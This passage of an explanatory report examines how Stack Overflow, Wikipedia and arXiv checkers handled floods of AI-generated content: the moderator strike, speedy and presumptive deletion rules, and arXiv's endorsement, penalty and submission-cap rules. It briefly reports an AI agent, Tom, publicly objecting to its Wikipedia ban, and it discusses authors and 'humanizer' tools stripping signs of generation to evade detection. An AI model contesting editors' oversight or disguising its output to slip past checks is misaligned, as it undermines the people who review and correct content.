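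Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, however the person had written them. This is fair to honest users because it punishes bad work rather than suspected AI use. But moderators would again have to establish that the answers were poor, which requires the slow expert reading that had overwhelmed them in December.

### The strike and the settlement

On 5 June 2023, moderators and other users stopped work. Their open letter accused the company of imposing "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content", according to Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*. By 9 June, the letter had well over 1,100 signatures, including those of more than 100 of the network's 538 official moderators, IT Brew reported. The company told Gizmodo that 11% of moderators were on strike, and later told IT Brew that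 22% were.

The fifth of the moderators who signed the letter did more than a fifth of the work. One of the letter's writers told IT Brew that the signatories included most of the network's most active moderation teams, and that spam now often stayed up for half an hour or longer. SmokeDetector, a volunteer-run program that found and removed spam, was also offline during the strike. Wu and colleagues interviewed a moderator who thought Stack Overflow's own moderators had the most leverage, because the site was so large that its queues would fill immediately without them.

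Generated answers triggered the strike, but they weren't its only cause. Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages from the network's discussion site and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and staff. Many traced the conflict to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning and others resigned in protest. In 2023, users were also angry that the company had stopped regularly releasing the sites' data to the public, a pause that added to the conflict. A former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have led to a strike in 2015. People willing to discuss a strike at length probably had stronger grievances than most, but the 2019 resignations support their account. The dispute is therefore better evidence of what happens when checkers distrust the people who set their rules than of how much checking they can handle.

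Negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange withdrew the instruction, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under an interim policy, a moderator could remove a suspected AI answer if it showed one "strong" sign of generation or several "weak" ones. Moderators didn't have to file their reasons each time, but they had to be able to give them if the company asked. The company also agreed to show a warning about the ban to anyone who pasted text into the answer box, and this warning takes none of the moderators' time.

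The list of signs stayed confidential at the moderators' request. The company had been willing to publish it, though Beaudette advised against it because the list could show people how to avoid detection. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, publish the signs they look for. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for accused users to dispute the evidence and for outsiders to measure how often the signs are wrong.

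One moderator commented that the new rules largely restored the old practice, except for the length of suspensions. Another warned that flags might wait a long time because so many had accumulated. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the confidential signs and revised procedures strengthened moderators' power to discipline users. Some contributors left anyway, several of them for Codidact, a similar site run by a non-profit. Codidact remained small, and one person involved told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

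### What the ban changed

The ban's effect is hard to measure because the ban came only days after ChatGPT's release. In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues compared changes on Stack Overflow with changes on a Reddit programming forum that had no such ban. They assumed that ChatGPT would otherwise have affected both in the same way.

After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. In a separate experiment with 440 participants, people who knew that a site restricted generated content made more effort to show their knowledge. This suggests that the ban not only removed bad answers but also gave careful contributors a reason to display their care, as the signalling argument predicts. But upvotes only measure readers' opinions of an answer, and readers had already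 judged some polished but wrong answers to be good.

Borwankar and colleagues also found fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors after the ban. The ban may have put newcomers off, as the company feared. But the comparison with Reddit is weakest here, because ChatGPT may have drawn more people away from Stack Overflow than from Reddit, and the comparison would wrongly count that difference as an effect of the ban. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) gives some reason to think Reddit's users mostly stayed. In Reddit communities whose questions a model could answer directly, monthly posts were about 5% higher than expected after ChatGPT's launch, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

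*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compares communities across the Stack Exchange network and reaches a different result. After banning generative AI, a community received about 13% more questions, while answers per question stayed about the same. The share of questions that got an accepted answer within the expected time fell by 3.3 percentage points.

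The study interprets the fall as a loss of efficiency, and human answerers may have been slower. But some of the answers that askers would have accepted without a ban may have been wrong. Acceptance data don't show whether a ban kept out good answers or bad ones, so this result doesn't show whether bans made the sites more or less useful. The two studies also disagree about the number of questions. In the network-wide comparison, ChatGPT's own effect seems less likely to be mistaken for that of a ban.

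### Why the site declined

Sources disagree much less about the fall in activity on Stack Overflow. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 212,775 questions with accepted answers in the period before the release and 157,187 in the period after, a fall of 26%.

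Overloaded moderation could have caused some of the 25% drop, if bad answers and wrongful suspensions drove people away. Or people may have stopped asking because a chatbot answered them at once. Only the first would be a failure of checking. We can't tell from the 25% figure how much each contributed, because ChatGPT's release set off both.

The questions people still posted suggest that chatbots account for much of the decline in contributions. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), which analyses two years of posts, finds that contributions fell faster after ChatGPT's release, while questions became longer and more difficult across programming languages. We would expect this if people took their easy questions to a chatbot and brought the hard ones to the site. Bad answers or heavy-handed moderation would have given people with hard questions just as much reason to leave. Stack Overflow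 also told Gizmodo that ChatGPT was reducing its traffic.

Some of the decline had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The web analytics firm SimilarWeb, also cited by Gizmodo, found that traffic had been falling since the beginning of 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Kabir and colleagues mention earlier research in which novices received rude and arrogant comments on the site, and suggest that a chatbot spares people the embarrassment of asking in public. ChatGPT appealed to people who had disliked asking there, even when its answers were worse.

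Fewer questions should make checking easier, but only if the people who can check the answers stay. Wu and colleagues cite research that found substantial falls in the number and quality of answers, particularly among heavy users. Heavy users are the most likely to notice a convincing mistake, and their help matters more because the remaining questions are harder.

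## Making removal as fast as creation on Wikipedia

A Stack Overflow moderator can delete an answer at once, but deleting a Wikipedia article usually requires a discussion that lasts about a week. A language model can write an article, with references, in about a minute. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* (2025), Ellia Lebleu, a founder of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, said that editors' tools "were made for a completely different scale." Lebleu said editors were worried because people could now produce bogus articles quickly and editors had no equally quick way to delete them.

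Wikipedia's editors had time for long deletion discussions when most articles took some effort to write. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" in which editors work hard enough on their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Someone who generates an article in a minute can break this contract, because several people may then spend hours dealing with it.

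Since August 2025, editors have adopted a series of rules that let a checker remove text after less and less investigation. The most recent rule reverses the burden of proof, so whoever wants to keep the text has to verify it. In principle, Wikipedia had long required people to supply sources for claims they added. But a footnote appears to meet that requirement, and an editor who doubts it has to find the source and read it.

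### Finding suspicious text

Editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and deal with AI-generated text. They list chatbots' habits, with examples from real articles, on Wikipedia's advice page about signs of AI writing. One common sign is inflated importance. In 2024, for example, the article on Catalonia's statistical institute described its founding as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The signs change over time, and by October 2026 the most common ones included Markdown (a formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't) and disclaimers about the availability of sources.

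The catalogue helps volunteers find suspicious text faster, but it doesn't shorten the check that follows. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a volunteer who finds a suspicious sentence is supposed to check whether the cited source supports it, and may then go through the author's other recent additions. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, volunteers found a generated passage with German and French sources. The sources existed, but a reader would have had to open them to discover that they were off topic and that the French one was about a different species.

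### Deleting the obvious cases without discussion

Under a process called speedy deletion, administrators could already delete obvious cases, such as gibberish and pure advertising, without a discussion if the page met a listed criterion. In August 2025, editors added criterion G15 for AI-generated pages. According to 404 Media, G15 covers pages containing text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and pages whose citations are clearly wrong. The citations may name works that don't exist or link to something unrelated, such as a paper on beetles in an article about computer science.

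An administrator can confirm these signs in a few minutes without knowing the subject. They are also good evidence that the author was careless. Lebleu argued that someone who leaves a chatbot's remarks in an article hasn't read it, so editors can safely assume that nobody has reviewed the rest. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* page gives the same rationale for G15, which covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that apparently had no reasonable human review.

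Editors kept G15 narrow partly because broader rules had failed. A proposed policy on large language models would have required authors to check and disclose all generated text and let editors summarily remove any that broke the rule, but the community never agreed to it. Lebleu said most editors opposed generated articles but disagreed about what to do with them, and didn't want to delete an article just because it sounded like AI. Editors avoided that dispute by leaving signs that depend on judgements of style out of G15. A high score from an AI detector isn't a valid reason for deletion under G15 either.

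Lebleu called G15 a "band-aid", and a review by Wiki Education suggests how much it misses. This non-profit runs courses in which students and others write for Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how the organisation ran a detector called Pangram on 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month checking them. Only 7% of these, about 12, had fake sources, but more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source for something it didn't contain.

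G15's test for bad citations would therefore have caught about 12 articles, while at least 119 had claims that their sources didn't support. G15 might have caught a few more, since some of the others may have contained a chatbot's remarks to its user. Most of the text that staff later removed had looked acceptable at first.

### From careless pages to all generated text

The next rules dealt with text that had no such obvious faults. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in full in Willison, 2025). It didn't cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader ban: Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for their own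 writing, provided the model adds no content of its own, and may use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance.

More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). That is a small group for a site of this size, but its agreement was a clear change from the earlier deadlock. Chaotic Enby, the editor who proposed the ban, described "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

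Before the ban, an editor who wanted to remove a generated paragraph generally needed to find something wrong with it. Now the editor only needs to establish that a model wrote it, as on Stack Overflow in December 2022. G15 seems to have changed in the same way. Its title was "LLM-generated pages without human review" in February 2026, and by October it was "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", with no mention of review.

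The ban doesn't make it easier to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. If the author denies using a model, editors still have to weigh the evidence case by case, and someone who has added generated text to a hundred articles can leave them with a separate case for each one.

### Removing text without reviewing it

By June 2026, Wikipedia had a guideline for such people, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they may assume that a whole series of that person's contributions breaks the rules. They can then revert the person's edits to existing articles without reviewing them. If the person is the only significant author of an article, editors can propose it for deletion. An uninvolved administrator deletes the article after five days if no one has removed the notice and the conditions are met.

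For presumptive removal, the author must have been blocked for AI use, have become inactive, or have admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. Otherwise, editors must agree on a public noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate. A blocked author must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. The contributions must also match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated. Whoever removes the text should link to the discussion that justifies the removal.

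Anyone may restore the text, but whoever does so takes responsibility for it. Before putting it back, they must closely review all the content and its sources, and rework it where necessary. Any editor can stop an ordinary proposed deletion by objecting, without having to do this review. For example, when Wiki Education's staff proposed deleting several articles full of invented content, other editors removed the notices.

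Wikipedia already treated people who repeatedly copied copyrighted text in a similar way. Editors also judge the paid translators of an organisation called OKA, some of whom use chatbots, by their record. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*, a translator who receives four justified warnings in six months for content that fails verification will be blocked. This rule punishes bad work rather than AI use, so editors have to check the sources at least four times before they can block a translator.

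### The time cost of an article with twenty citations

Suppose a generated article has twenty citations, and finding each source and comparing it with the article takes 6 minutes. A full check then takes 2 hours. In the ordinary route, a patroller might do the full check and open a deletion discussion, three other editors might spend half an hour each checking five citations, and an administrator might spend 10 minutes reading the result. Together they would spend 3 hours and 40 minutes on an article that took its author a minute. The article may still survive, because the discussion is mainly about whether the subject deserves an article. If it does survive, someone has to rewrite it. For this reason, Wiki Education cut some articles on suitable subjects down to a few reliable sentences.

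If the article still contains a chatbot's remarks to its user, G15 applies. The editor who notices them might need 2 minutes and the administrator another 2, and nobody has to check the citations.

Now suppose that the same person has written thirty such articles, without leaving obvious traces. Ordinary discussions of all thirty would take 110 hours. With presumptive removal, editors might spend 7 hours examining a few articles and agreeing on what to do, and then 4 minutes on each of the thirty, for a total of 9 hours.

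| Route | Checkers' time per article | Who checks all twenty citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3 hours 40 minutes | The patroller |
| G15 | 4 minutes | Nobody |
| Presumptive removal of thirty articles | 18 minutes | Anyone who wants to keep the article |

If other editors want to keep three of the thirty articles, they spend 2 hours verifying each, or 6 hours in all. The total is then 15 hours instead of 110. Most of the time saved comes from not fully checking the other 27 articles, some of which may have been sound.

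The burden falls on whoever wants to keep the text because finding a fault in an article takes much less work than establishing that it has none. If half of an article's twenty cited claims are unsupported, an editor who checks three at random has about a seven in eight chance of finding at least one of them in 18 minutes. Showing that all twenty are supported would require checking every one.

Wiki Education moves the work of searching sources from the checker to the author. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the author to confirm every claim by quoting the passage that supports it. The text can return if the author does this. Staff only have to compare each quotation with the claim. If that took a minute per citation, the checker would spend 20 minutes on our article instead of 2 hours. But the organisation works with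 students whose professors can insist that they answer, while elsewhere on Wikipedia, someone who has pasted in an article may never respond.

### How much generated text reaches Wikipedia

The best-known estimate, from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), is that 4.36% of the 2,909 English articles it examined, all created in August 2024, contained significant generated content. The paper used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, each set to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write one. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles (5.36%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.30%). The estimate is GPTZero's share less one percentage point for false alarms.

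Only 45 articles, or 1.5%, were flagged by both detectors. These are very likely AI-generated, because the two never raised a false alarm on the same older article. But the true share could be well above 1.5%, since each detector may miss text that the other catches. Flagged articles had fewer references and were less well connected to the rest of Wikipedia, so they were probably worse than average even when their claims were correct.

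Generated text makes up a smaller part of the encyclopedia as a whole, most of which predates ChatGPT. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of language models on Wikipedia articles at about 1% in certain categories. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The methods and dates differ too much to tell how much of this gap is due to Wikipedia's editors. No comparable estimate for Wikipedia's new articles in 2026 seems to exist.

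Among Wiki Education's students, the share of contributions that Pangram flagged as AI-generated rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to a peak in spring 2025. The share fell to just above 10% after Wiki Education began training participants and sending automatic warnings. In autumn 2025, 5% of participants added flagged text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25% that Wiki Education had projected from the earlier trend. There was no comparison group, and some participants may have learned to avoid detection instead of writing for themselves.

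There is less evidence on the load on checkers, and what exists is testimony. No one appears to have published a count of G15 deletions, although one could be compiled from Wikipedia's public deletion log. There also seem to be no published data series for 2025 and 2026 showing how much generated work lengthened the backlogs in new page patrol and draft review. During the discussion of G15, a reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (2026) says the ban came about because more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and editors were overwhelmed. The new rules plausibly save a lot of time, but nobody has measured how much.

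### Mistaken removals

Presumptive removal will delete some good work. In Wiki Education's review, nearly a third of the flagged articles did not fail verification. If nine of our thirty articles were sound and other editors rescued three, Wikipedia would lose six sound articles. Under the new rule, editors remove unexamined text from these authors instead of leaving it in, so Wikipedia now risks losing correct information rather than misleading readers.

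Editors reply that anyone can restore what they remove. This safeguard works better for reverted edits, which remain visible in an article's history, than for deleted articles, which only administrators can read. An editor can ask for a deleted article to be restored, but only if they know it existed.

A better defence is that a sound article isn't worth much to the project until someone has verified it. Wiki Education concluded that its staff would spend far more time verifying generated articles than researching and writing the articles themselves. After editors banned an AI agent called Tom, it objected in blog posts that its edits cited verifiable sources, as 404 Media reports in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Tom's edits may well have been correct, but the citations couldn't establish that, because most of the articles that failed Wiki Education's check also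 cited real sources.

This defence depends on how often generated text is wrong. The review covered articles from 2022 to the first half of 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Wiki Education still reported frequent verification failures in July 2026, but gave no new count. If nine in ten generated articles were now sound, presumptive removal would be much harder to justify, and editors wouldn't routinely notice because they don't review what they remove. They could find out by checking a random sample of the removed text. Lebleu said in 2025 that Wikipedia has "no firm rules" and that editors can revisit these decisions as the technology changes.

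Editors can also accuse the wrong person. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who had edited for 16 years wrote that they were wrongly accused of adding generated text to an article, and that their formal complaints were dismissed or rejected. This is one person's account of an ongoing dispute, but such errors are bound to happen. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether text was generated about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor.

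That could be too optimistic. According to the advice page on signs of AI writing, the experts in one study recognised 90% of generated texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. Suppose they read 1,000 new articles and a model had written 44, which is close to the estimated share for August 2024. They would correctly flag about 40 and wrongly flag about 32, so people would have written more than four in ten of the flagged articles. Editors who also check the citations should do much better. Those who rarely use language models would probably do worse, since people like them did only slightly better than chance in the same study.

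The rules partly account for this. Under the March 2026 guideline, editors need more than signs of style to justify sanctions, and they should consider whether the text complies with Wikipedia's main content policies. The cleanup guide suggests asking an author about a suspicious text before accusing them. Presumptive removal has a weaker safeguard for inactive editors, and it counts anyone with five or fewer edits to articles in the past 30 days as inactive, which includes many casual contributors. Editors still need evidence that the person used AI, but the person may not be there to dispute it.

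### Authors who remove the signs

Anyone can read the catalogue of signs, including people who want to hide their use of a model. An author who deletes the chatbot's greeting and replaces the invented references can get past G15 without making the article more accurate. Well-meaning editors can cause the same problem by tidying a generated article's style without correcting its false claims. According to the advice page, editors should not treat the signs themselves as the problem, because removing only the signs could make generated text harder to detect.

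It isn't clear how often authors disguise generated text successfully. Wiki Education says it has no good way to tell how much Pangram misses. It also expects "humanizers", programs that rewrite generated text to look human, to become more sophisticated. Presumptive removal helps somewhat, because an author who leaves signs of generation in a few articles can lose the disguised ones too. But the author can start again under a new name.

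Since 24 September 2026, the English Wikipedia's visual editor has by default warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning takes none of the checkers' time and may stop people who didn't know about the ban, but it won't stop someone who removes that data before pasting.

Editors can catch even a well-disguised article by checking whether its sources support its claims, which takes 6 minutes per citation in our example. One volunteer has built a tool that looks for mismatches between claims and their sources, but Lebleu says it too makes mistakes.

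## Moving the check elsewhere: arXiv's entry requirements and penalties

arXiv's volunteer moderators, who spend about a minute on a paper, check much less than a Wikipedia patroller does. They don't follow the argument, repeat the analysis or look up the references. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, calls their check "the one look approximation to peer review" in an interview with Data & Society.

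Ginsparg says the abstract and individual paragraphs of a generated paper can look reasonable, and readers notice that something is badly wrong only when they try to follow the logic. His son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes he had a complete paper with figures and references, instructions for submitting it to arXiv, and advice to register with an institutional email address because arXiv treated one as a sign of credibility.

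arXiv doesn't have enough people to read every paper closely. Since October 2025, it has instead moved parts of the check to journals and conferences, to established authors, and to the people who submit.

### Good writing as a sign of good research

A moderator who spends a minute on a paper sees mostly prose, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing and promotional language had become bad signs in model-assisted preprints. They measured complexity from the length of sentences and words. To find model-assisted preprints, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for later abstracts with similar word choices.

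Moderators can't simply distrust complex prose, because it was still a good sign in papers that people wrote themselves, and moderators would first have to know which papers those were. The link between complex prose and quality may also have changed since mid-2024, as models have become much better at writing and research.

The same study suggests that authors who use models submit more papers. After an author's first abstract with signs of a model, their output on arXiv rose by about 36% relative to that of similar authors. Models may not have caused all of this rise, since an author in a productive spell writes more abstracts that the detector might flag. The rise was 43% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers are therefore probably sound research by people who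 used to struggle to write in English.

### How many papers arrive

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts for three Septembers. Ginsparg supplied the figure for September 2025, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the figure for October 2026. The last column shows the total time moderators would need if they looked at each paper for one minute.

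| Month | Submissions | Time for a one-minute look |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 164 hours |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 343 hours |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | 433 hours |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 673 hours |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 703 hours |

Submissions took eight years to double, then only two to double again. But 703 hours a month, shared among 300 volunteers, would be less than two and a half hours each. The doubtful papers are the greater burden. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had climbed and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had climbed even faster. September's submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

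Suppose a doubtful paper takes 20 minutes to check. If one in ten of September's papers were doubtful, checking them would take about 1,350 hours, twice as long as the first look at all the papers. If the doubtful share rose from 5% to 10%, it would add as much work as doubling all submissions would add to the first look.

Computer science accounts for about half of arXiv's papers, with 136,823 posted in 2025 (*Article statistics for 2025*). In a critique of arXiv's rules, Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026. Computer scientists also adopted language models early. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that by September 2024 models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers, compared with up to 9% in mathematics.

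### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review or survey articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv announced the rule in *Attention Authors*. If the author doesn't send proof that the article was accepted, arXiv will probably reject it.

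Surveys were an early problem because, unlike experimental papers, they need no new result and can consist entirely of summaries, which a model writes in minutes. A good survey takes judgement about which results matter and which questions remain open, but a moderator can't easily tell in a minute when that judgement is missing. arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, and in a statement quoted by 404 Media it complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

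Moderators now only have to look for proof that a survey has been accepted, while referees judge the survey itself, which takes far more expert time. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, collected about 28,000 referee reports in 2024, or nearly four per submission. If each report takes 3 hours, four take 12 hours, 720 times as long as a one-minute check by a moderator.

The rule can still save time overall if most authors give up. Suppose 500 authors a month had been sending surveys to arXiv, and 50 of them now go through peer review. Moderators save about 8 hours of first looks, plus any time they would have spent on doubtful cases, while referees spend 600 hours. Some of the referees' hours aren't extra work, since some of the 50 would have submitted to a conference anyway.

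The posting figures don't show how well the rule worked. arXiv posted 13,732 computer science papers in October 2025 and 11,386 in November, a fall of 2,346, or 17%. That is more than one would expect from a rule aimed at "hundreds" of surveys, and the monthly count had swung by similar amounts earlier in the year. The figures also leave out rejected papers, so they don't show whether people stopped sending surveys. If they did, other kinds of paper more than made up for it, because arXiv's total submissions rose by more than half in the following year.

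The rule also delays good work. A position paper about a current controversy may be out of date by the time referees approve it. arXiv replies that it never officially accepted these types of article and only let moderators make exceptions. According to The Decoder, the rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social impacts of technology. That is little help to someone with a timely argument but no new data. Stanford Digital Repository offers to host such papers for Stanford's own authors, but other authors must find another host, where computer scientists may be less likely to see their work.

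### Endorsement by an established author

Until January 2026, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an author may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and co-wrote a paper that another of its authors has already submitted.

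Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending "some rubbish to arXiv". Ginsparg had found that the growth in rejections came mainly from new submitters, not from long-standing authors who had changed their habits.

The work now falls on established authors. Endorsing a student takes a supervisor very little extra work, because the supervisor already knows what the student can do. A researcher asked by a stranger has to read the paper or say no, and saying no is quicker. Newcomers without colleagues on arXiv will therefore have the most trouble, even if their research is good.

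In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for a provisional route in which its own staff would review such papers. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one side's account, but the reply fits the purpose of the rule, which was to spare staff from reviewing everyone without an endorser.

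Nobody seems to have published figures on how many papers the rule kept out. Submissions passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March, two months after the rule took effect, though they might have grown faster without it. Endorsement also only controls who can submit. An endorsed author with a language model can submit far more often than before, and Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author.

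### A year's suspension for unchecked output

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. The examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. Authors face a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable venue has accepted them. Sigurðsson later described milder terms in CERN Courier, saying that arXiv requires prior acceptance in some cases and typically lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

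Wikipedia's criterion G15 relies on much the same signs of carelessness. Dietterich told Nature that authors who don't check such simple things may not be checking anything else.

The best evidence on how common invented references are comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which searched databases of scholarly work for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references also fail to match, for instance because software misreads the title, so the study estimated invented references from the rise in failures above the rate before language models. By this estimate, about 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025, or roughly 3,350, were invented.

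The team, which includes Ginsparg, also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. References in these were 4.5 times as likely to be invented as those in accepted papers, so moderators were turning away some of the worst work without checking reference lists. Still, an estimated 78.8% of invented references were in papers that arXiv accepted.

Most of these references were scattered through ordinary papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which at most a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by 0.1 points. Full enforcement would therefore penalise many authors who had added a few of a model's suggestions to a genuine bibliography. Some researchers think a one-year penalty is too harsh for a first offence.

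Full enforcement would also take a lot of work. If each affected paper had two invented references, there would be about 1,700 such papers a month. Handling them at half an hour per case, including appeals, would take 840 hours, more than a first look at every submission. A section chair has to confirm each ban, according to The Next Web. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that arXiv can judge so many cases, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Richardson adds that if arXiv punishes only a few, authors will have little reason to change.

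Occasional punishment can work if it is severe enough. Suppose checking a paper's references takes 80 minutes, an unchecked paper has a 10% chance of containing an invented one, and an author would give 200 hours of work to avoid suspension. The author should then check the references if arXiv catches at least one offender in fifteen. That would mean about 110 cases a month, which would take 56 hours of work. If the author would give only 20 hours to avoid suspension, arXiv would have to catch two offenders in three.

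This reasoning applies to authors who know about the rule and have a reputation to lose. It doesn't apply to a paper mill, a company that sells authorship of papers, if it can keep finding new names. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that informal evidence suggests a few people produce much of the slop. If that is right, suspensions would do more good. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread over many papers, but a small group of people could still have written a large share of those papers.

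Software can flag suspected cases, but a person still has to judge them. Zhao and colleagues avoided labelling any single reference as invented, because a missing title may be an ordinary error. Sigurðsson says that arXiv has many possible tools, but that testing and installing them takes a lot of work and they soon go out of date as models change and users adapt.

Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objects that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their work. The penalty's effect on authors is unknown, because no one appears to have published a count of suspensions and Zhao and colleagues' data end before it was introduced.

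### Whether referees can take on the work

Each of these rules sends some authors to peer review, so arXiv now relies more on referees, who are mostly volunteers too. Referees can do some things that moderators can't. Among papers that showed signs of language-model use, ICLR's referees gave lower scores to those with more complex prose, which suggests that they weren't simply impressed by the writing. Apart from mathematical papers with computer-checked proofs, most papers still need an expert to follow the argument.

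But experts are hard to find. According to Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*, the journal's editors sent 2,113 requests to get reviews for 100 articles, or about 21 per article. Of the people they asked, 58% never replied and 29% declined. The editors needed even more requests per article in 2024, so language models may have little to do with the shortage. These figures come from one psychology journal, so they don't show how much spare time computer scientists have.

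Referees also miss many of the errors for which arXiv suspends authors. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained an invented reference, and half of those were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. More than 100 of these EMNLP papers were accepted to the main programme or its companion volume, *Findings*.

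An author could therefore send arXiv a survey with proof of acceptance and still be suspended for citing works that don't exist. The referees may have assessed the argument well without looking up the references, in which case neither they nor the moderators have checked them.

Extra work may also make reviews less reliable. 404 Media notes that some referees have cut corners with ChatGPT, partly because of the demands on their time, and that journals and conferences have caught them doing it. If a referee pastes in a model's report without reading the paper, the author gets the proof of peer review that arXiv asks for, but no expert has checked the paper. A moderator who sees only the proof of acceptance can't tell whether the referee read it.

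### A limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv also began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three in progress at once. Rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. She calls the new limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

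Avasthi objects that arXiv is now limiting how much science is published to what its moderators have time to check. A researcher whose AI tools produce sound results every week has to hold some of them back. arXiv could answer that unlimited submission also harms careful authors, who wait longer when moderators are busy with other people's papers. But the limit applies to a careful author's third paper of the month just as it does to a careless author's.

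In the first month of the limit, submissions rose by 4% to a new record. The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit by having different co-authors submit, since it applies only to the person who sends the paper. Even if no one did this, about 21,000 people sending two papers each could produce October's total. A limit per person can cap the total only if arXiv also restricts how many people may submit, so the limit makes arXiv more dependent on endorsement.

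## Rationing reviewers' attention in open-source code review

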